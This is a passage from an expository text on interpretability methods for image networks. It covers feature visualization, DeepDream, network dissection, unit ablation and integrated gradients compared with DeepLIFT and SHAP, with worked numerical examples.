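- **Clipping by contribution** does the same to the pixels that matter least to the activation. To estimate a pixel's contribution, the program multiplies its value by its gradient, which is much faster than rerunning the network without each pixel.

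Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of settings and picked four by looking at the pictures they produced. They could guess the class from these pictures in nearly every case. Their preferred combination used a little decay, a blur every four steps, and no clipping. They chose settings that made the pictures recognizable, but a recognizable picture may not accurately show what the unit responds to.

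Still, the synthetic pictures sometimes showed things that photographs did not. One fifth-layer unit responded most strongly to dogs' faces, and none of its nine most activating photographs contained flowers. But when Yosinski and colleagues watched the unit's live response to a scene, they saw that it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic pictures partly showed this response to flowers.

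The year before, *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) had built smoothness into the objective itself with a penalty called total variation, which grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. In a row of four pixels, the squared differences add up to 3 for an alternating pattern (0, 1, 0, 1), 1 for a sharp edge (0, 0, 1, 1), and only ⅓ for a gradual ramp (0, ⅓, ⅔, 1). The penalty therefore suppresses noise but also replaces sharp edges with gradual ones. If the differences are not squared, the edge and the ramp both give 1. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that this version kept edges sharper but left isolated spikes in the image.

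### Reconstructing a photograph from a layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi used this penalty mainly for representation inversion. They ran a photograph x₀ through the network, recorded all the activations Φ(x₀) of one layer, and threw the photograph away. Starting from random noise, their program then looked for an image with nearly the same activations by minimizing

‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x),

where R(x) is the penalty on unnatural images. If the layer has discarded some detail, such as an object's exact position, then images that differ in that detail fit the activations equally well. Running the search several times gives several reconstructions, and their differences show what the layer has discarded.

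Several layers of the 2012 network kept enough information for photographically accurate reconstructions. Higher layers allowed more variation in the reconstructions. Mahendran and Vedaldi obtained several different-looking images from the 1,000 class scores alone, and the network gave these images nearly the same scores.

Inversion needs only the layer's activations, whereas the deconvolutional network also needs the switches recorded at every pooling layer. Inversion is also easier to check than activation maximization because its result can be compared with a correct answer, while nobody knows in advance what a picture of a single unit should look like. When Mahendran and Vedaldi inverted HOG, an older set of hand-designed image measurements, on 100 photographs, the average error in the reconstructed measurements was 28.1%, compared with 66.2% for an existing method.

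In their 2015 paper, Mahendran and Vedaldi showed that the same program could invert a layer or visualize a unit. It inverts a layer by matching all of the layer's activations to a target, and visualizes a unit by maximizing that unit's activation without constraining the others.

### Learned generators and several pictures per unit

Penalties on contrast or roughness are crude descriptions of natural photographs. In 2016, Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a neural network to supply a better one, in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks via deep generator networks*. A generator is a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic image. The program leaves the generator G and the classifier fixed and changes only the code z:

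z ← z + η·∂a(G(z))/∂z.

Because every candidate image comes from the generator, the search is unlikely to produce static. *Feature Visualization* rates images from learned models of this kind as the most photorealistic, but warns that it may be unclear which parts come from the classifier and which from the generator. In an extreme case, a generator that could draw only dogs would produce a dog even for a unit that detects wheels.

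Even a realistic image may show only part of what a unit responds to. A class such as "dog" includes close-ups of faces and whole animals seen from the side, and the search usually settles on one view. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune therefore started the search from varied photographs in the dataset, hoping each run would reveal a different aspect of the unit. According to *Feature Visualization*, this had limited success.

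Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several pictures at once for the same unit. To make the pictures differ, their program recorded which feature maps in a layer were active together for each one, and penalized pictures with similar records. In one case, a single picture suggested that a unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Some of the varied pictures had no eyes, so the unit seemed to respond mainly to fur. The photographs that activated the unit most broadly confirmed this, and one of them showed a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture.

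The reward for difference can also introduce details unrelated to the unit, such as extra eyes. Some units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to more than one kind of subject. One responded to cats, foxes and cars.

### Shifting and rotating the image

*Feature Visualization* reports getting good pictures without a learned generator. Before each of 2,560 steps, its program shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, enlarged or shrank it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and shifted it again by up to 8 pixels. A noise pattern that activates a unit only when it lines up exactly with the network's pooling blocks stops doing so after a shift, while a picture of an eye still activates an eye detector. Optimization therefore favours patterns that still activate the unit after small movements.

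Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also changed how the program measures a step. They described the image as a sum of waves, from broad to fine, and rescaled the waves so that all frequencies had equal energy, then did something similar with the colours. This doesn't change the maximum of the objective, but the program takes a different path towards it, and fine noise builds up more slowly along the way. They could not tell whether this only speeds up the search or also leads it to a different peak. In their experience the pictures looked much better, though a fair comparison was hard because each version needs its own settings.

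### Inceptionism and DeepDream

In one experiment for the 2015 Google post *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev and colleagues started from random noise and adjusted it to raise the network's response for a class such as "banana". This worked only after they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs.

The pictures for "dumbbell" all included a muscular arm. Mordvintsev and colleagues suggested that the network might never have been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it, and that visualization could help to correct this kind of training fault. The explanation is plausible, but the post reports no test of it. Testing the network on photographs of dumbbells lying on the floor would have shown whether it needed the arm to recognize a dumbbell or merely gave a higher score when there was one.

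In the experiments that became DeepDream, the program starts from a photograph and strengthens whatever one layer already responds to. The released code, *Deep Dreams (with Caffe)*, maximizes the norm of the layer's activations, which amounts to maximizing half the sum of their squares, ½Σaᵢ². The derivative of this quantity with respect to each activation aᵢ is aᵢ, so the program pushes up a unit with an activation of 5 five times as hard as a unit with an activation of 1.

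Because nobody has chosen a unit or a class, the photograph determines which units are active at the start. If a cloud slightly activates units that respond to birds, the first step makes the cloud more birdlike. Those units then respond more strongly, and the next step increases their activation further. Maximizing lower layers adds strokes and simple ornaments, while maximizing higher layers adds animals and buildings.

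The code works through four sizes of the image, each 1.4 times the last, and takes ten steps at each size. It shifts the image randomly by up to 32 pixels before each step. If the user repeatedly enlarges the result slightly and feeds it back in, the original photograph eventually stops affecting the result, and the process can start from noise instead.

Miller's *DeepDream* describes one of Mordvintsev's first results, from May 2015. Mordvintsev gave the program a picture of a cat and got back a creature with extra eyes on its head and haunches and doglike features all over its body. Miller attributes the doglike features to the training photographs, which included 118 breeds of dog and only a few kinds of cat. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka released the code in *DeepDream* (2015) on 1 July, after programmers and artists asked how the pictures were made.

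A DeepDream image is weaker evidence about a network than an image of what a single unit responds to. It depends on the photograph, the choice of layer and the responses of many units, so an eye that appears in the sky cannot be traced to any one of them. Google later drew a similar contrast between DeepDream and the 2017 work on what individual neurons do.

### How much of the picture comes from the network?

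The activation a(x) is the only part of the objective that comes from the network under study. The researcher adds everything that makes the image readable, and these additions can also affect what it shows.

| Restraint | What it adds to the picture |
|---|---|
| Decay | Moderate contrast |
| Blurring or total variation | Smooth surfaces and soft edges |
| Clipping | An empty background |
| Random shifts and rotations | Patterns that tolerate small movements |
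| Learned generator | The look of the generator's training images |

*Feature Visualization* arranges these restraints on a scale. With none, the search produces adversarial noise. At the other end, researchers pick photographs from the dataset, which are realistic but may mislead. *Feature Visualization* also makes the main argument for synthetic images, which is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely tends to appear alongside it. *Diverse feature visualizations of early layers of CNNs* (2018) likewise judges optimization more useful than searching for photographs. The separation can fail, as it did with the dumbbells, where the arm appeared in the synthetic pictures too.

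Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) measured how useful the pictures are to people in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a unit, either synthetic images made by the 2017 method or natural photographs, then chose which of two new photographs would also activate it strongly. With synthetic images they were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so the images did carry information about the unit. With natural photographs they were right 92% of the time, and they were also faster and more confident. When they saw only one example per unit, they were right 65% of the time with synthetic images and 73% with natural photographs.

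This task may favour photographs, because the test images were photographs too, so participants could match whole scenes without knowing which part activated the unit. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) came closer to testing the claim about causes. It asked participants which of two patches of a photograph, when covered, would change the unit's activation more. Participants were right about 60% of the time without any pictures of what the unit responds to and about 67% of the time with synthetic images. Natural photographs helped about as much, whereas synthetic images should have helped more if they were better at isolating causes.

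These studies measured average performance on particular tasks, so they don't rule out cases like the flower-detecting unit, where a synthetic picture showed something that the top photographs did not. Researchers can also use synthetic images to answer questions that they can't answer with a fixed set of photographs. For example, they can maximize two units together to see how their features combine. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert checked their pictures against photographs and wrote that feature visualization alone would never give a completely satisfactory understanding.

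Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) raised a more basic doubt in *Don't trust your eyes* by altering trained networks so that a unit behaved normally on natural photographs while its visualization showed a picture they had chosen. One way was to add a small circuit that distinguishes natural photographs from the synthetic images that arise during the search. The circuit passes on the unit's normal response to photographs, but replaces its response to synthetic images with one that leads the search to the chosen picture. Someone who inspected only the visualization would be wrong about what the unit normally does.

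Training is unlikely to produce such a circuit by accident, so this shows only that visualizations can be made misleading. But Geirhos and colleagues also found that ordinary networks process synthetic images very differently from natural ones. This is a problem for the method because a unit may reach a high activation through different lower units for the synthetic image than for photographs, though it doesn't prove that any particular picture is wrong.

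Geirhos and colleagues also proved that visualizations can reliably explain only a very small set of functions, which does not include neural networks in general. For example, the two-pixel classifier's best image is proportional to its weights, so anyone who knows that the classifier is linear can predict from the image which of two photographs will get the higher score. A deep network could have the same best image and respond in almost any way to everything else. Geirhos and colleagues suggested restricting the structure of networks to make their visualizations more reliable.

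## How did network dissection measure what a unit detects?

Someone still has to look at a picture of a unit and decide what it shows. In 2017 Bau and colleagues replaced that judgement with a score. Their method, network dissection, compares where a unit is active in a photograph with where people have marked things such as a dog, a wheel or a brick wall, and gives the unit the label that fits best. They also used the score to settle a dispute about whether single units are worth studying.

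### Random combinations of units

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, questioned the practice of inspecting units one at a time. Two of them, Dumitru Erhan and Rob Fergus, had helped develop methods for visualizing single units. The paper represents a layer's activations as a list of numbers, φ(x), in which each unit is one entry. A random direction v assigns a random weight to every entry, and φ(x)·v is the weighted sum.

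Szegedy and colleagues found the test images that gave the highest values for each unit and each random direction. In a network for handwritten digits, the top images for one unit shared a diagonal stroke, and those for one random direction shared a round stroke at the top. In AlexNet, the 2012 network, the top photographs also seemed to share features in both cases. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that there is "no distinction" between single units and random combinations, and that the meaning lies in the layer as a whole. If so, calling a unit a dog detector tells us little, because a random mixture of units would have looked just as meaningful.

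In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) reported results that made single units look more important. They trained a network with AlexNet's design on 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries. The training labels named the scenes but not the objects in them. Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that activated each unit most strongly, named their common theme, and marked the regions that did not fit. In each layer, about 60% of the units had a theme that fitted more than 75% of their regions.

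In the last pooling layer, 15 units responded to buildings and six to lamps, each to a different type. The number of units that detected an object correlated more strongly with how useful the object was for telling scenes apart (0.84) than with how often it appeared (0.54). This suggests that the network learned to detect objects because doing so helped it recognize scenes. But 115 of the layer's 256 units did not detect objects.

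These results did not refute Szegedy and colleagues, because the workers never saw the top images for random directions. Szegedy and colleagues had judged their rows of images by eye, without counting how many looked meaningful. To compare units with random directions, researchers needed a score they could apply to both.

### Scoring a unit against labelled photographs

Bau and colleagues first combined five existing image collections into one called Broden, with labels for 1,197 concepts. These include scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and a pixel can have several. A pixel on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black". Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, put its size at 60,000 images. On average, an object has 491 examples and a scene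 has only 38.

The program runs the network on every image and records the unit's feature map. It then sets the unit's threshold at the activation that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all images. The method needs no backward pass, so it avoids the problems of the gradient and deconvolutional pictures.

The feature map is much coarser than the photograph, with only 13 by 13 cells in AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The program therefore interpolates between cells to enlarge the map to the size of the labelled image, then marks every pixel at or above the threshold as active.

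The last step measures the overlap between the active pixels and the pixels labelled with a concept. The score is called intersection over union:

IoU = (pixels both active and labelled) / (pixels active, labelled or both).

The program adds up both numbers over the whole dataset before dividing. It leaves out images that have no labels for the concept's category, since nobody has checked those images for the concept.

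Suppose a unit is active on 400 pixels, people have labelled 500 pixels "dog", and 100 pixels are in both groups. The union is 400 + 500 − 100 = 800 pixels, so the score is 100/800 = 0.125. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector for a concept if its score is above 0.04, so this unit counts as a dog detector. Suppose also that 2,000 pixels are labelled "grass" and the unit is active on 60 of them. The union is 2,340 pixels and the score is 60/2,340, or about 0.026, so the unit doesn't count as a grass detector. If a unit scores above 0.04 for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest score.

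In the example, the unit easily passes the cut-off of 0.04 even though three quarters of its active pixels are not on dogs. The cut-off is this low partly because the unit is active on so few pixels, which limits its score. If a concept covers 10% of the dataset, a unit active on 0.5% of it can score at most 0.5/10 = 0.05, even if every active pixel is on the concept. Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks.

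A unit's label depends on the activation threshold. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer account of the method, describes one unit that responds to paintings and another that responds to horses. With a looser threshold, the best label for both is "brown". Under the strict threshold, the label reflects only a unit's strongest responses and ignores the weaker ones.

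To check the labels, Bau and colleagues showed people the 15 most activating images for each unit and asked whether a phrase described most of the highlighted patches. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, people had found 194 of the 256 units interpretable. For these units, raters accepted 71% of the labels from network dissection and 91% of the labels written by people. In the first layer the figures were lower, at 37% and 82%, partly because Broden has few words for simple patterns. Some disagreements were reasonable, as when people wrote "windows" for a unit that the program labelled "chequered".

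### Rotating a layer

Bau and colleagues used this score to test the claim about random directions. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes and applied a random rotation to their activations. A rotation replaces the 256 activations with 256 new numbers, each a weighted sum of all the old ones, and can be exactly reversed. For a layer of two units with activations 3 and 1, a 45-degree rotation gives (3 − 1)/√2 ≈ 1.41 and (3 + 1)/√2 ≈ 2.83, and rotating back gives 3 and 1 again.

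The rotation loses no information, so it need not affect accuracy. If f(x) is the layer's output and g is the rest of the network, the original classifier computes g(f(x)). The rotated layer outputs r = Qf(x), where Q is the rotation. If the rest of the network is changed to undo the rotation first, it computes g(Qᵀr), which equals g(f(x)) for every image.

The rotated layer matched 80% fewer concepts than the original layer. If random directions were as meaningful as units, it should have matched about as many. The number of matched concepts fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on ImageNet, and the number fell in both.

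The researchers also retrained the layers above the rotated one from scratch, to see whether a network could learn from rotated activations. The retrained network reached 51.7% accuracy, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without the rotation. So a network can do about as well with units that match few concepts, and something about ordinary training must favour units that match many.

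Random directions may have looked so meaningful to Szegedy and colleagues because a few top images can make a direction look more selective than it is. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, one of the new directions after a rotation seemed to detect heads, and its top images were very consistent. Over the whole dataset, though, it overlapped with heads less well than the best single unit did.

I think the experiment refutes the claim that units and random directions are equally interpretable, at least for these networks and concepts, but it does not show that units are the best directions to study.

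A carefully chosen combination of units could match a concept better than any single unit does. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that researchers often find such combinations, while many single units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features.

### Comparing networks

Bau and colleagues also used the method to compare networks by counting how many different concepts the units of a layer detect. In AlexNet, colours and textures dominated the lower layers, and most detectors for objects and parts appeared in the last convolutional layer. ResNet detected the most concepts, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained on scenes detected more concepts than networks trained on ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects.

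This count favours layers with more units. When Zhou and colleagues divided it by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first. After AlexNet's fully connected layers were removed, tripling its last convolutional layer to 768 units produced many more detectors but changed accuracy by only about half a point. Widening the layer further to 2,048 units added few new concepts.

The training task also affected which detectors a network had. Networks trained on tasks that need no human labels, such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or adding colour to black-and-white pictures, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. The colouring network had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour.

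Bau and colleagues then varied how they trained AlexNet on scenes. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each training step, and batch normalization rescales a layer's activations to a standard range.

| Training | Accuracy | Detectors in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with dropout in the fully connected layers | 50.0% | Baseline |
| Without dropout | 49.2% | More for textures, fewer for objects |
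| With batch normalization | 50.5% | Far fewer |

Batch normalization slightly improved accuracy but made the units much harder to label. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its activations during training, which would have much the same effect as the rotation they applied themselves. The effect of dropout depends on where it is applied. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018), Zhou, Sun and colleagues added dropout to the last convolutional layer itself and found far fewer interpretable units there.

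### What a label can miss

Network dissection can find only the concepts in its dataset. Zhou and colleagues give the corner of a room as an example of a concept that Broden lacks. The method may also miss a unit that responds only to the legs of wooden stools, because the unit's response covers too little of the area labelled "chair". And if several units represent a concept together, the method may find no detector for it.

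A unit may also respond to things its label leaves out. One GoogLeNet unit responded to both horses and dogs, and another to both jets and white ellipsoids. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network on scenes, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. They found that a unit's old and new concepts often shared a colour or texture, so "white dog" may have been a poor description of this unit even before retraining. In fully connected layers, which network dissection does not cover, *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) found units that responded to quite different images, including one whose visualization combined a yellow dog with a bathtub.

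Gale and colleagues objected to the word "detector". They tested units that network dissection had labelled as object detectors and found that these missed many images of the object and responded to many images without it. They also criticized the use of the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly, as in the 2014 scene study. Their AlexNet data contained an average of about 720 correctly classified photographs per class, so a unit's top 60 images could all show lamps even if the unit missed most lamps.

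*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) shows that a unit can score well on one measure and poorly on another. An "airplane" unit with an IoU of only 0.09 distinguished ImageNet's two airplane classes from the other 998 with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, which is the average of its accuracy on airplanes and its accuracy on everything else. If it were equally accurate on both, then in a test with 100 photographs per class it would correctly pick out about 171 of the 200 airplanes, but would also respond to about 14,400 of the other 99,800 photographs. Such a unit is a poor airplane detector by itself, though it still gives the next layer useful evidence.

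### Switching units off and on

Overlap with a concept does not show that the network uses the unit, because a unit could respond to beds without affecting the layers above. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers have to change the unit's activation and see what happens to the output.

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this by setting units to zero. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the ones that matter most. For each unit they calculated

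selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation for its favourite class and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 6 for "goose" and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues found that a unit's selectivity was a poor guide to its importance. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In a convolutional network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Almost all of this effect came from the early layers. In a large ImageNet network, removing selective units did no more damage than removing others. They warned that studying highly selective units, or using activation maximization, might be misleading.

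They also pointed out that they had measured selectivity for classes, not features. A wheel detector responds to cars, buses and bicycles, so it may have low class selectivity even if it responds only to wheels. Their result therefore does not directly apply to most of the units that network dissection labels.

Zhou and colleagues replied that average accuracy can hide large losses in individual classes. They took an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene and removed a unit that responded to beds. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15 points for bedrooms and 23 points for youth hostels. A loss of 15 points in one class out of 365 lowers the average by only 0.04 points. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points.

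The worst-hit class among 365 will usually show a sizeable loss, even if the damage is spread at random. Zhou and colleagues therefore also removed random directions from the rotated layer, and the worst losses were smaller than those from removing units. This supports their view that units specialize, and is also compatible with the results of Morcos and colleagues, since a unit can matter a lot for a few classes and very little for the average across classes.

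In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues removed groups of units from a VGG-16 network trained on scenes. They ranked the 512 units of the last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced the network's ability to tell ski resorts from other scenes. Network dissection had labelled the top four as detectors of snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (chance is 50%) |
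|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% |

Removing the 20 most important units lowered accuracy over all scenes only from 53.3% to 52.6%. So a small group of units carries most of the information about ski resorts. The evidence for these units' labels is weaker, because Bau and colleagues chose them by their effect on accuracy and then noted that the labels made sense.

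Their experiments on a generator of church pictures tested the labels more directly, because this time they chose the units by label. Switching off the 20 units that best matched "tree" removed 53.3% of the tree pixels across 10,000 pictures. The buildings stayed, and the generator filled in walls and windows where the trees had been. Since almost half of the tree pixels remained, other units must also help draw trees.

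Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings, in a size and style that suited each one. Setting the same units to the same activations in the sky or on a tree almost never produced a door. Their effect therefore depends on the activations around them, and a label for each unit cannot show this dependence.

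## How does integrated gradients divide a prediction among the inputs?

Network dissection labels a unit by its responses to many photographs, but it doesn't explain why the network gave one particular photograph a high score. Saliency maps do address that question, but they can show zero for an input that had a large effect on the output. In 2017 Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to fix this. They also listed properties that any attribution method should have, and claimed that only their method has all of them. Mathematicians later found errors in that claim, but could repair most of it.

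### When the gradient is zero

Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate the fault with a network that has a single input, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). The output is 0 at x = 0, rises steadily to 1 at x = 1, and stays there. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, because a slight change to x has no effect. A saliency map would therefore mark x as irrelevant, even though moving x from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1. Researchers call this gradient saturation, and it can happen whenever an input contains more than enough evidence for a classifier's prediction.

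Covering parts of the input can fail for the same reason. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a network with two inputs whose output rises until the inputs add up to 1 and then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output unchanged, so covering them one at a time suggests that neither matters. A photograph of a car could produce this result if it shows two wheels and the classifier needs only one.

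Integrated gradients avoids the problem by also measuring the gradient at weaker versions of the input. In the one-input example, the method raises the input from a baseline of 0 to its actual value of 2. The gradient is 1 over the first half of this range and 0 over the second half, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying the average by the distance, 2, gives an attribution of 1, which equals the rise in the output.

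### The formula

For a network F, an input x and a baseline x′, the attribution to input i is

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x_i′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

If x is a photograph and x′ is a black image, raising α from 0 to 1 gradually brightens the image from black to the full photograph. The integral averages the pixel's gradient over these dimmed versions, and the factor in front is the difference between the pixel's values in x and x′.

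In practice the program replaces the integral with a sum over m evenly spaced steps:

IG_i(x) ≈ (x_i − x_i′) × (1/m) × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂x_i, for k = 1 to m.

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the result within 5% of the integral, although a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the change in output between the baseline and the input, and to use more steps if they don't. Each step requires a backward pass, so the method takes far more computation than a saliency map, but it uses the ordinary gradient and needs no changes to the network.

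### Dividing a product

A network that multiplies its two inputs, F = x₁x₂, shows why the route from the baseline matters. Its output is 6 at (2, 3) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

People who work with linear models often multiply each coefficient by its input to see how much that input contributed to the prediction. The equivalent for a deep network is gradient times input. The gradient of x₁x₂ at (2, 3) is (3, 2), so this method gives 3 × 2 = 6 to the first input and 2 × 3 = 6 to the second. The total is 12, twice the function's output of 6.

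With integrated gradients, the program computes the gradient along the straight line of points (2α, 3α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The gradient at each point is (3α, 2α), so its average along the line is (1.5, 1). Multiplying these averages by the inputs, 2 and 3, gives 3 for each input, which adds up to 6. If the program approximates the integral with 20 steps, it gets 3.15 for each input, and the total is 5% too high. With 100 steps, it gets 3.03 for each.

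Suppose the program instead raises x₁ from 0 to 2 and only then raises x₂ from 0 to 3. While x₂ is 0, the product stays at 0, so x₁ gets nothing. The whole rise happens while x₂ is changing, so x₂ gets 6. In the opposite order, x₁ gets 6 and x₂ gets nothing. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) explains these shares as areas. On a graph with x₁ across and x₂ up, the share of x₁ is the area under the path and the share of x₂ is the area above it. The straight line cuts the 2-by-3 rectangle in half, so each input gets 3.

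All of these divisions add up to 6, so the total alone can't tell us which one is right.

### Three axioms

Sundararajan and colleagues first looked for an experiment to identify the best attribution method. One existing test altered the pixels with the highest attributions and measured how far the network's score fell. But the altered photographs look unnatural, and the score might fall just because the network was not trained on anything like them. Another test measured how much of the attribution landed inside a box around the object. But the surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, may be legitimate evidence for the prediction. In every test they could think of, they could not tell whether a bad result came from the altered data, the network or the attribution method.

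They therefore started from axioms, meaning properties that an attribution method should have. Let A_i(x, x′, F) be the attribution to input i.

- **Sensitivity:** If the input and the baseline differ only in input i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then A_i(x, x′, F) ≠ 0.
- **Implementation invariance:** If F(z) = G(z) for every possible input z, then A_i(x, x′, F) = A_i(x, x′, G) for every i.
- **Completeness:** The attributions add up to the change in output, ΣA_i(x, x′, F) = F(x) − F(x′).

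The gradient fails the sensitivity axiom, as the one-input example shows. The deconvolutional network and guided backpropagation fail it too. Sundararajan and colleagues demonstrate this with the network

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)).

If x₁ is 3, the output falls from 2 to 0 as x₂ rises from 0 to 2, so x₂ affects the output. But the signal that returns to the rectifier on x₂ is never positive, and both methods discard negative signals, so they give x₂ an attribution of zero for every input.

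Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output on every input get the same explanation. Two training runs can produce such networks with different weights, and Sundararajan and colleagues thought that this accident shouldn't change the explanation. Completeness is most useful when people use the output as a number, as in a model that sets insurance premiums.

Integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms, with one technical exception. The proof of completeness in the 2017 paper assumes that the gradient exists almost everywhere, but Lerma and Lucas point out that it must exist along the path. For max(x₁, x₂), the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along the line where the gradient doesn't exist. Completeness holds for networks built from rectifiers and pooling as long as the path doesn't follow such a line.

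### Relevance propagation, DeepLIFT and SHAP

Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015, starts from the output and divides it among the units of each layer in turn, working back to the pixels. Shrikumar and colleagues report that its original rules amount to multiplying the gradient by the input, apart from a scaling factor and some adjustments for numerical stability. In that form, it also gives an input no credit where the output is flat with respect to that input, even if the input contributed to the prediction.

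DeepLIFT compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. If a rectifier's input differs from its reference value by Δx and its output differs by Δy, the backward pass multiplies the signal by Δy/Δx instead of the gradient. In the one-input example, the rectifier's input changes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the multiplier is 0.5 even though the gradient is zero. DeepLIFT then gives the network's input x an attribution of 1, as integrated gradients does, but needs only one backward pass.

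However, DeepLIFT violates implementation invariance. The network g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) has the same output as f for every input. At (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks, while DeepLIFT gives 1.5 and −0.5 for f but 2 and −1 for g. This is a fault if the question is which inputs led to the output. It may not be a fault if the question is how the network computed the output, because f and g contain different steps.

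SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee published in 2017, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs one at a time. For x₁x₂, x₁ gets 0 if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, so its average is 3, the same as with integrated gradients. The two methods can give different results for other functions. The table compares them for a baseline of zero, where an input that has not yet been added is set to 0.

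| Function and input | Output | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients | Average over all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁x₂ at (2, 3) | 6 | 6 and 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1) | 216 | 540 and 108 | 180 and 36 | 170 and 46 |

For the minimum of two inputs, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the smaller input, which limits the output. The Shapley value, which averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added, gives each input half because the output stays at 0 until both have been added. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. DeepLIFT's basic rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues considered this misleading because both inputs matter to a minimum, so they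 designed a second rule that comes closer to the Shapley value.

Averaging over every order is impossibly slow for photographs. An image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, so even a single order takes 10,000 runs of the network. Averaging also requires running the network on pictures that mix black pixels with real ones. Integrated gradients instead uses dimmed versions of the whole photograph, which are probably more like the images the network was trained on.

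SHAP also handles missing inputs differently from the table, by averaging the output over cases that share the inputs already added. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that this can give credit to an input the model never uses. Its example is a model that outputs y² and ignores x. In nearly all cases x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5, but in one very rare case both are 5 and the output is 25. Learning that x is 5 identifies the rare case, so x gets half of the 22.5 difference between that output and the average. The paper reports the same problem in a model that predicts the progress of diabetes, where seven of the ten inputs had no effect on the prediction but still received attributions. Sundararajan helped invent integrated gradients, so he is not a neutral judge, but anyone can check the arithmetic. The result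 applies to SHAP's definition with the training data as the set of cases, and the approximations researchers use in practice can behave differently.

### Questions, translations and molecules

The 2017 paper applies integrated gradients to two networks for text and to one for chemistry, as well as to photographs.

The first text network predicts what type of answer a question needs, such as a number or a date. The phrase "how many" received high attributions in questions about numbers, which matches a rule people already used. "Total number" did too, which suggested a new rule. In a question about the basketball player Charles Oakley, the network treated the word "charles" as a sign that the answer should be yes or no. The network still classified the question correctly, so its output would not have revealed this mistake. The other text network translates English into German. Its attributions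 matched German words with their English equivalents, so that "und" depended mostly on "and", and "morgen" on "morning".

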